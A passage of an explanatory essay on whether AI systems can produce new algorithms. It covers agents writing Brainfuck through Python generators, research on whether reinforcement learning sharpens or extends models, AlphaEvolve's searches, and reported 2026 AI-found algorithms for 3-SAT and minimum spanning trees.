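One can read the agents' success as evidence against the interpolation argument. Brainfuck programs of 24,500 characters that add signed integers must be very rare in any training collection, if they occur at all. Yet the agents wrote such programs, and they passed tests on inputs the agents had never seen. If distance from the training data determined what these systems could do, GPT-5.4 should not have solved 319 of 320 problems in four obscure languages.

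Critics can cite the same success as support for their view of the model inside the agent. GPT-5.4 and Opus did well by writing Python, presumably the language they knew best, and having a program produce the code in the unfamiliar language. The strategy was familiar too, since compilers also translate a convenient notation into a cruder one. When the agents had to write Brainfuck themselves, they solved about a third of the problems.

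Both readings fit the results because they concern different systems. The first is about an agent with a workspace, and it counts against the third premise, that tools and search can't make up for what a model lacks. Tools made up nearly all of the difference for the strongest agent, at least where the obstacle was unfamiliar syntax. The second reading is about what a model writes directly, and it still gives the first premise some support. That support is limited because writing long Brainfuck programs by hand would be error-prone even for someone who knew the language well, and the researchers didn't test human programmers.

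The strategy also resembles the written reasoning steps that Liang, Yuan and Zhou studied, which turned one unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. *Code over Words* (2026) describes a similar approach to games whose rules change. A model writes the current rules as a Python program, and a conventional planning program uses it to search for good moves. In each case, the model's own contribution is closer to what it has learned than the finished result is.

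Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. Brainfuck has been public since 1993, and Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in a public code collection. They don't claim that the languages were absent from the training data, and outsiders can't check whether they were. The agents also had access to each language's rules, so they had to apply those rules but not discover them.

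### A new language is not a new design

All 80 problems have well-known solutions, which the top models could write in Python without error. A sorting program in Brainfuck has different wording and a different syntax tree from one in Python, but it can use exactly the same algorithm. Most of the novelty here is therefore in the wording and syntax rather than the design. The problems test whether a system can transfer a known algorithm to an unfamiliar language, and a system that fails them may still be able to devise new algorithms.

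The agents sometimes adapted an algorithm to the language. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus had to check whether one word is a rotation of another, as "terwa" is of "water". The usual method is to write the first word twice and search for the second word inside the result. Opus considered this but decided that searching for text was too hard in Brainfuck, so it sensibly planned to use another standard method, comparing the second word with each rotation of the first.

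The generators are better candidates for a new design, since the agents had to work out how to organise them. But Opus and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies, arrived at much the same structure. Both wrote a Python class that tracks the pointer, named cells, and built decimal arithmetic from a few basic operations such as moving and copying. The task may leave few other sensible options, or both models may have drawn on the same published practice in writing compilers, and neither explanation requires them to have invented anything.

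An agent could in principle have found an algorithm that suits Brainfuck better than any known one. The scoring offered no extra credit for this, because any program that passed the six tests got full marks. The agents that have found new algorithms worked on problems where the known methods were not good enough.

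## Whether trial-and-error training adds new program designs

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, not for matching existing code, so it could lead the model to designs that its training data don't contain. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some think it only sharpens the model, making it write more often what it could already write. Others think it can produce discoveries, meaning correct programs that the model practically never wrote before. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the model, the third premise of the interpolation argument holds for this kind of training.

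### How a model learns from its own attempts

Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem.

1. The model writes a group of programs for one request, often 8 or 16.
2. A test runner executes each program and gives it a reward r, such as 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

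$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

4. It adjusts the weights so that programs with a positive A become more probable and programs with a negative A less probable.

If one program in a group of four passes, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The passing program then has A = 1.73, and each failing program has A = −0.58. In a group of 16, a single passing program has A = 3.87, so the method gives rare successes a large weight.

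If every program fails, all the rewards equal the average and every A is 0, so the rewards don't change the weights. (In practice, a tiny number added to σ prevents division by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability. Codex solved its scrambled-string problem about once in 200 attempts. At that rate, 92% of groups of 16 contain only failures. At one success in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 gives any signal.

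Some developers therefore reward partial success. *ExecVerify* (2026), for example, sets the reward to the share of tests a program passes. A program that passes six tests out of ten earns more than one that passes two, so the model can learn even from a group without a complete solution.

### The evidence for sharpening

If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the model should beat its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts. Its lead should disappear with more attempts if training only makes it more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, code and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each model got tens or hundreds of attempts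 per problem. In one run, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics and tested it on other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The code results showed the same pattern and are easier to interpret, because a model can guess the answer to a mathematical problem but is very unlikely to pass a full set of program tests by luck. Yue and colleagues list which of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model solved one that the base model did not and failed four that the base model had solved.

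The number of attempts, k, matters in such comparisons. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that trained models outperformed their base model at every k up to 32, the largest it tested, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model sometimes overtook the trained models only at values above 32.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give, though they checked only two problems. A model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, however, beat its base model at every k, so a small model can learn to solve more problems when given suitable examples. Yue and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning rarely finds such examples because there are too many possible texts to explore. The model samples texts close to those its earlier training made likely, and texts further away are mostly nonsense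 and receive no reward.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models question by question, with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. The table counts the questions both models solved at least once, those only the trained model solved (gained) and those only the base model solved (lost).

| Trained model | Weights | Both | Gained | Lost |
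|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. A success that occurs once in several thousand attempts may turn up in one set of samples and not in another, even if both come from the same model. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it poorly explains 48 against 175, but it could explain 16 against 23. The code results are similar. On one version of LiveCodeBench, an earlier ProRL model gained 10 problems and lost 21, while the 7-billion-weight AceReason model gained 5 and lost 6.

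Both studies support sharpening as the usual result, but Wu and colleagues also found exceptions. One task was to colour 20 connected points so that no two neighbours had the same colour. On the first attempt, the base model solved almost none of these problems, while ProRL solved 88%. ProRL solved all of them within eight attempts, but the base model solved only 90% within 4,096. The measured gain in ability would therefore be large if each model had 100 attempts, but might disappear with many thousands.

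### Rare programs and impossible ones

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues note, it has some chance of writing any finite program. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot add programs to the model's support, the set of programs with nonzero probability. The dispute is about programs so improbable that nobody would ever see the base model write them.

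Repeated failure sets only an upper limit on that probability. If a model fails n times in a row, one can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 8,192 failures, the limit is about one in 2,700.

Wu and colleagues also analyse an idealised form of training that treats each problem separately. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and lowers the probability of incorrect answers to compensate. This might raise the share of a model's programs that solve a problem from 1% to 50%. But if 99 out of 100 correct sorting programs use quicksort and one uses merge sort, the ratio stays 99 to 1, because a pass-or-fail reward is the same for every correct program. Even a large rise in the number of solved problems is therefore weak evidence of new designs.

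In this idealised training, pass@k cannot fall. The drops in pass@k in the table must come from the ways real training differs from the ideal, such as learning from a few samples at a time and using one set of weights for all problems. Shared weights can also help, because what a model learns from one problem may make a solution to another more probable.

### A puzzle language with no published solutions

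The strongest evidence for discovery comes from DELTA, Sun and colleagues' collection of coding tests. It includes their puzzle language about robot factories. Each robot carries a tape of colours, such as RBRR for red, blue, red, red. A "puller" removes the first colour and sends the robot along a different route depending on that colour, while a "painter" adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR, anywhere.

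Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. It failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. The researchers then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles without showing it any solutions.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learned nothing, because every group contained only failures. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stopped, and almost no program passed every test. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs passed. Then the success rate jumped, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

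Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but Nanda's network got its training examples right long before its jump, while this model was still failing on its training puzzles. Successes were probably too rare at first for the model to learn from. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of one in 1,000 would give less than one working program per step on average.

The researchers print one program from before training and one from after, both for the sequence BRRR. Both programs track how much of the sequence they have matched, but they differ in what they do when the next colour doesn't fit.

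| Matched so far | Next colour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Reject the robot | Keep looking |
| B | B | Reject the robot | Continue from the new B |
| BR | B | Reject the robot | Continue from the new B |
| BRR | B | Reject the robot | Continue from the new B |

The earlier program accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR, so it wrongly rejects RBRRR. The later one finds the sequence wherever it starts.

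The program after training is a finite-state machine, a standard design for finding a sequence in a text. But the base model had already written in its failed attempt that it would simulate one, so in this example training corrected the details of a known design and did not add a new one. The DELTA result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can practically write, but it is much weaker evidence that the training can produce a new algorithm.

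### When partial credit is not enough

The same method failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colours such as BR to the front of the tape. The partial score rose a little and then stopped rising, and no program passed all its tests.

Painters can only add colours to the end, so these puzzles need a trick. A factory can paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by B and R. It can then move the original colours one by one from the front to the end until the marker comes up, and remove the marker. The tape RRB changes as follows:

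| Step | Tape |
|---|---|
| Start | RRB |
| Add the marker and BR | RRBYBR |
| Move the original colours to the end | YBRRRB |
| Remove the marker | BRRRB |

A factory that has only part of this procedure would usually output the wrong tape. HAS programs can improve more gradually. A program that accepts only tapes beginning with the right sequence still answers correctly for many tapes, and recognising the sequence in more places earns more credit. This difference may explain why partial credit helped with one family and not the other, although Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the failure more generally to the family's difficulty and the model's capacity.

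Easier puzzles can replace partial credit if they call for similar methods. After the model had practised on basic puzzles, the researchers trained one copy to recognise patterns in tapes and another to read tapes as binary numbers, two kinds of puzzle that are about equally hard. The copy trained on patterns went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles, while the other made little progress.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 mathematical problems near the limit of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method extended what the models could solve, but some of the new ideas came from the teacher's solutions.

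*Select and Improve* tested more directly whether a model finds a missing method by itself. The researchers taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with scrambled number symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number, while in others it had to find the starting number from the result. One version of the model learned to apply the operations in order, another learned to undo them starting with the last, and a third learned both but chose between them at random.

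All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the version with both methods solved at least 95% because it had learned when to use each. The other two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and the researchers saw no new method appear. In this experiment, reinforcement learning improved the choice between known methods but did not give the other two versions the method they lacked. A larger model or longer training might give a different result.

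### Whether success on a trained family is extrapolation

By the end of training, Sun and colleagues' model had practised on hundreds of HAS puzzles. The test puzzles used the same template with different target sequences, so solving them was interpolation relative to the new training set. A critic can fairly say that reinforcement learning had moved the training distribution until it covered the test.

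This objection applies to the test score but not to how the model learned to solve the puzzles. Nobody gave it a working HAS program, so it had to write the first ones itself, and the base model had not written any in thousands of attempts. For the third premise, distance is measured from the original training programs, not from those the model found by trial and error.

The researchers gave the model a great deal of help by supplying the puzzles, the tests, the rules of the language and a reward for partial progress. At each step, training could only favour programs that the current model could already write. But as the model changed, so did the programs it could write, and after hundreds of steps it was writing programs that the original model practically never wrote. It is reasonable to call each step sharpening and the total change discovery, so the two sides are partly describing the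 same process at different scales.

Testing the trained model on problems outside the family it was trained on is a stricter test of extrapolation. Sun and colleagues did this with another set of problems, in which the model writes a Python function that calculates where a bouncing object will be at a given time. They trained the same kind of model on 6,000 basic scenes from six groups, including scenes with gravity, a rotating container or several objects. After about 200 steps, success on the training scenes rose sharply to around 70%. The table gives the trained model's results on other scenes. Before training, the model had solved almost none of the harder or combined scenes.

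| Test scenes | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| New basic scenes | 70–85% |
| Easy scenes | 50–75% |
| Medium scenes | 15–50% |
| Hard scenes | Under 10% |
| New combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Perfectly repeating paths | Near 0% |

Even the "easy" scenes are one level harder than the basic scenes in training. At each level, the containers are smaller and have more sides, and the objects move faster, but the laws of motion stay the same, so an exact simulator would solve every scene. The falling scores suggest that the model's programs used approximations that were good enough for slow scenes with few collisions.

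In this test, Boden's transformational creativity is represented by scenes with repeating paths, where an object starts in exactly the right position and direction to bounce back and forth in a fixed cycle. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could not find the different kind of solution these scenes demand. They may be right, but the ordinary laws of motion still apply, so an exact simulator could handle these scenes without any new idea. The failure could also come from the same inexact collision handling that hurt the model on hard scenes.

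### New combinations of skills

The good results on combined features contrast with earlier work on mathematics by some of the same researchers. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program for a rotating container with gravity can join separate modules for rotation and gravity. A mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning to connect the two skills.

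He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how models combine operations on lists and other data structures. In a single-operation problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) in the list 1, 2, 3. A combined problem might then require deleting the first item and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. The researchers trained one copy of each model on single operations and another on sequences of operations.

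Training on single operations often improved those operations but brought little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. On these problems, the success rate of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as problems grew longer, although it handled each operation nearly perfectly.

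He et al. attribute this partly to the accumulation of errors. If a model gets each operation right 97% of the time, it gets 30 in a row right only about 40% of the time. It also has to continue from intermediate states that it never encountered during training on single operations.

The two results need not conflict, because He and colleagues' models had to carry out every operation themselves, whereas in the bouncing simulations the computer carried out the operations. The model writes no more code for a simulation with a thousand steps than for one with ten. If this explanation is right, results on models that carry out procedures themselves will often understate how well code generators can combine skills.

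Better performance on new combinations can also come from sharpening. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained models to translate sentences into formal commands and queries, then tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. Reinforcement learning usually beat further imitation of correct answers by a few percentage points. In one of the largest improvements, accuracy on commands longer than those in training rose from 11.9% to 23.4%. But the advantage was mainly in a model's first answer, and the two training methods gave similar results when models had more attempts. This matches Park and colleagues' result on arithmetic puzzles, where the base model could already write most of the structures that training made common.

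### Training with a verifier, and larger models

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more if they could interact with their environment over several turns instead of receiving one reward at the end. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models this way, using a verifier that checks proofs of a program's correctness and reports errors in them. The success rate on new problems rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one test and from 56.3% to 100% on another. Higher success rates alone don't show whether training added new abilities or sharpened existing ones, but the trained model also improved in a proof language that its reinforcement learning had not included. The benefit was therefore not confined to the kind of problem used in training, and the model seems to have learned something general about working with a verifier.

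The models in the work on sharpening and DELTA have at most 32 billion weights, and most have under 15 billion. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-weight models lost fewer solved questions than the smaller ones, but they were also trained differently and given somewhat different tests, so size may not be the reason. The results therefore may not apply to leading commercial generators, whose developers rarely publish the matching base models needed for a pass@k comparison.

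The rewards in these experiments, like the scoring of the Brainfuck problems, gave no extra credit for a new design, regardless of model size. A reward for speed or for beating the best known solution would encourage new designs.

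## New algorithms found by AI systems, and where they still fail

Some AI systems that search for programs under such a reward have found previously unknown algorithms. In October and November 2026, language models found new algorithms for two famous problems, 3-SAT and minimum spanning trees, where success depended on a proof instead of a test score.

### Proposing and scoring programs

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. In both, a language model proposes changes to programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, likens the process to natural selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that repeats five steps:

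1. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few other successful programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt with a description of the problem.
3. The language model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score. The database favours high scores but also keeps different kinds of program, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

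The model's weights stay the same, unlike in reinforcement learning, and progress accumulates in the database. People write the evaluator and a first program, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files with hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
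| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, with better results from better models |

The programs that come out can be very short. Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine, and AlphaEvolve found this rule for ranking the machines:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

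Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each, and −5.25 if it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory. The rule therefore avoids leaving machines with plenty of free memory but no free processor capacity. Google adopted it after tests in a simulator, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The formula is new and useful, but it is part of an existing scheduler, so a critic could reasonably say that it isn't a new design.

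### Multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a new way to multiply matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of its products are

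$$p = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad q = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

Their sum p + q is the top right entry. Computing this entry that way saves no multiplications by itself, but Strassen's method reuses p and q for other entries and saves one multiplication over the whole matrix.

Strassen's method multiplies two 2×2 matrices using 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so one can apply the method twice, first to the blocks and then inside them. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

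All methods of this type have the same form. They compute r products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, and then add up the products with further weights:

$$m_k = \Bigl(\sum_i u_{ki}\,a_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j v_{kj}\,b_j\Bigr), \qquad c_l = \sum_{k=1}^{r} w_{kl}\, m_k$$

Finding an algorithm means finding the weights u, v and w. For 4×4 matrices with r = 48, the 2,304 weights must satisfy 4,096 equations to give the correct result for all matrices. Finding weights that satisfy them all is very hard, although checking a proposed set is easy.

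The language model improved a program that searches for these weights, rather than writing the weights itself. The first version used ordinary gradient descent from random starting values. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty that pulls the weights towards whole and half numbers, and a step that occasionally replaces values at random, among other changes. The evaluator ran each program from several random starts and rounded the resulting weights, so that the method had to be exactly right. It then scored the program by the smallest number of multiplications reached and how often the program reached it.

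Novikov and colleagues report AlphaEvolve's results for multiplying matrices of 16 sizes. It improved on the best known method for 14 sizes and equalled it for the other two, 3×3 and 5×5. They also tried it on more than 50 problems in other parts of mathematics, and it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

Methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but engineers couldn't apply them repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. They can do this with the new method. For complex matrices with 1,024 rows, applying it repeatedly takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The version AlphaEvolve found saves nothing for real matrices of practical size, because it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three real multiplications.

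The search program combines noise, penalties and gradient descent, all standard tools in machine learning, in a new way. The 48-step algorithm it found is new by the strictest test, because nobody had known one for 56 years. It has the same general form as Strassen's, though, so the discovery was exploratory in Boden's terms. Even if the language model only interpolated when it wrote the search program, the system as a whole produced an algorithm unlike any in the training data, much as agents with metaprogramming used familiar Python to produce unfamiliar Brainfuck.

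### What the model and the search contribute

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's parts one at a time to measure how much each mattered. They tested this on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Change | What the system did instead |
|---|---|
| No evolution | It gave the model the same first program every time |
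| Small model only | It used one small language model instead of a mixture |
| No context | It left out the added information about the problem |
| No full-file evolution | It could change only the part of the program that measures error |
| No evolved prompts | It used fixed instructions instead of improving them too |

All five changes made the results on matrix multiplication worse. The researchers tried only the first and third on the kissing number problem, where both also made the results worse. The model and the search therefore both contribute. The first row is the most informative about the interpolation argument, because without evolution the system samples many answers to one request. For the same amount of computation, building on earlier answers produced better results. The comparison doesn't show how well the search would perform without a language model, for example with random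 edits.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of new program structure and better-chosen numbers in 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on mathematical and programming contest problems. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type but not the most useful. The odds of raising a program's score were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed its architecture as for other edits.

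The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program the language model found in the full run. In one geometry problem, a tuned program from the middle of the run scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run. Much of the later progress in these runs therefore needed no new design, though the earlier progress may have needed one, since the language model had already shaped the programs that the researchers tuned.

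The searches were also wasteful. About 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier on the way to the same program. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts behind 36 improvements, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score, so the improvements did not depend on a single lucky program. However, each run had only 100 rounds, and the systems studied did not include AlphaEvolve.

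AlphaEvolve's results don't depend entirely on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. For example, two conditions might be "x or y or not z" and "not x or z or w". Making x and z true satisfies both. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so each additional variable doubles the work of trying them all. Problems in chip design, scheduling and many other fields can be written in this form.

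Computer scientists know faster methods than trying every assignment, but until October 2026 the time each one needed still grew exponentially with the number of variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.4, for instance, ten more variables would multiply this minimum by 16. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another.

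OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, Lance Fortnow gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm needs for n variables and m conditions:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The O stands for constants that the formula doesn't specify. The important factor is log log n/√log n, which multiplies n in the exponent. As n grows, this factor eventually falls below any constant c, so no c can satisfy the hypothesis. But it falls extremely slowly. The table shows its value using base-2 logarithms. Trying every assignment corresponds to a factor of 1.

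| Number of variables | Factor in the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 0.31 |

Even if the hidden constant were 1, the algorithm would gain nothing unless the input had more than 65,536 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the real threshold is much higher. The version in the main text tries every assignment when there are fewer than 2^(10,000,000,000) variables. A faster version in an appendix does the same when there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026) gives a threshold of 10^10,000 variables in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

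No computer could store such an input, so neither algorithm will ever beat brute force in practice. Existing software is far better than brute force on many real problems. Most of it uses conflict-driven clause learning, which tries values and, whenever it reaches a contradiction, adds a condition that rules out the same mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

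The theoretical result covers conditions with any fixed number of variables, and applies to counting solutions as well as detecting whether one exists. But as Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, it doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast algorithm.

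### How the models found it, and what people did

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the website that hosts the paper, its label for human understanding reads "some parts".

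OpenAI's proof also has a formal version, but people had to make the argument readable. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily report, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. OpenAI did not pay them or require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

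Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reprints Mazor and Pass's statement on the use of AI. They credit themselves with the main ideas behind their constructions but say they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible approaches. People therefore contributed little to the original discovery but a good deal to explaining it.

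An evaluator that timed programs could not have guided a search to OpenAI's algorithm. The algorithm is provably faster than brute force, but only on inputs too large for any computer to hold. On smaller inputs it does the same thing as brute force, so it would have scored no better.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of connections that joins all the points of a network. Suppose a company wants to link four towns, and the possible cables are A–B for 1 million, B–C for 2 million, A–C for 3 million and C–D for 4 million. A standard method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that would close a loop. This method selects A–B and B–C, skips A–C because A and C are already linked through B, and selects C–D, for a total of 7 million.

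Sorting the cables makes this method slower than linear, so doubling the number of cables more than doubles the time. Since the 1990s, researchers have known an algorithm that uses random choices to run in linear time on average. For decades, nobody knew whether a deterministic algorithm, one without random choices, could also run in linear time.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on November 23, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses it in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson says that using AI in this way has become standard.

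This case also shows how hard it is to define a new algorithm. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm and proved that, up to a constant factor, it is as fast as any other that learns about costs only by comparing them, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm also relies only on comparisons, theirs must run in linear time too. The new work would provide a second fast method and, more importantly, the first proof that linear time is possible.

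### New ideas or known techniques

The experts' comments on these two results don't settle whether the ideas are new. Khanna, Putterman and Song say where their main ideas came from, but that doesn't show whether the ideas recombine known techniques. Fortnow's posts on 3-SAT are about the algorithm's speed and its consequences, and Impagliazzo's complaint was about readability.

Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that settling P versus NP will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his informal proofs, but within five years it was finding proofs itself.

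Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including research on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and on tensors, the arrays of numbers behind fast matrix multiplication. One of them, a 2024 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, connects tensors with the time needed to solve another hard problem, set cover, so people had already linked tensors to questions of this kind. The list doesn't show which ideas the new proof depends on, but it suggests that the model drew on several established fields.

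In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known mathematical tools, though apparently no one had applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture, so few looked for a counterexample.

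Scientific American describes another AI proof as a combination of methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects more such cases, because experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. A solution that requires only known methods can then remain undiscovered.

If the 3-SAT algorithm is also a combination of known techniques, it still counts against the second premise of the interpolation argument, because an algorithm that refutes a 27-year-old hypothesis is a new design by any reasonable standard. A defender can reply that 14 million tokens of reasoning amount to a search, and that interpolation alone would not have found the right combination. This defends the second premise but undermines the third, because the defender concedes that search was also needed.

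### Where success is hard to check

In his review of the AI-written compiler, Lattner attributes such successes to clear, verifiable goals. He thinks current systems excel when, for example, a program has to compile, pass tests or run faster, because they can then keep refining their attempts. New abstractions are different because nobody can yet measure whether they succeed. His examples from compiler history are new intermediate representations and models of optimisation.

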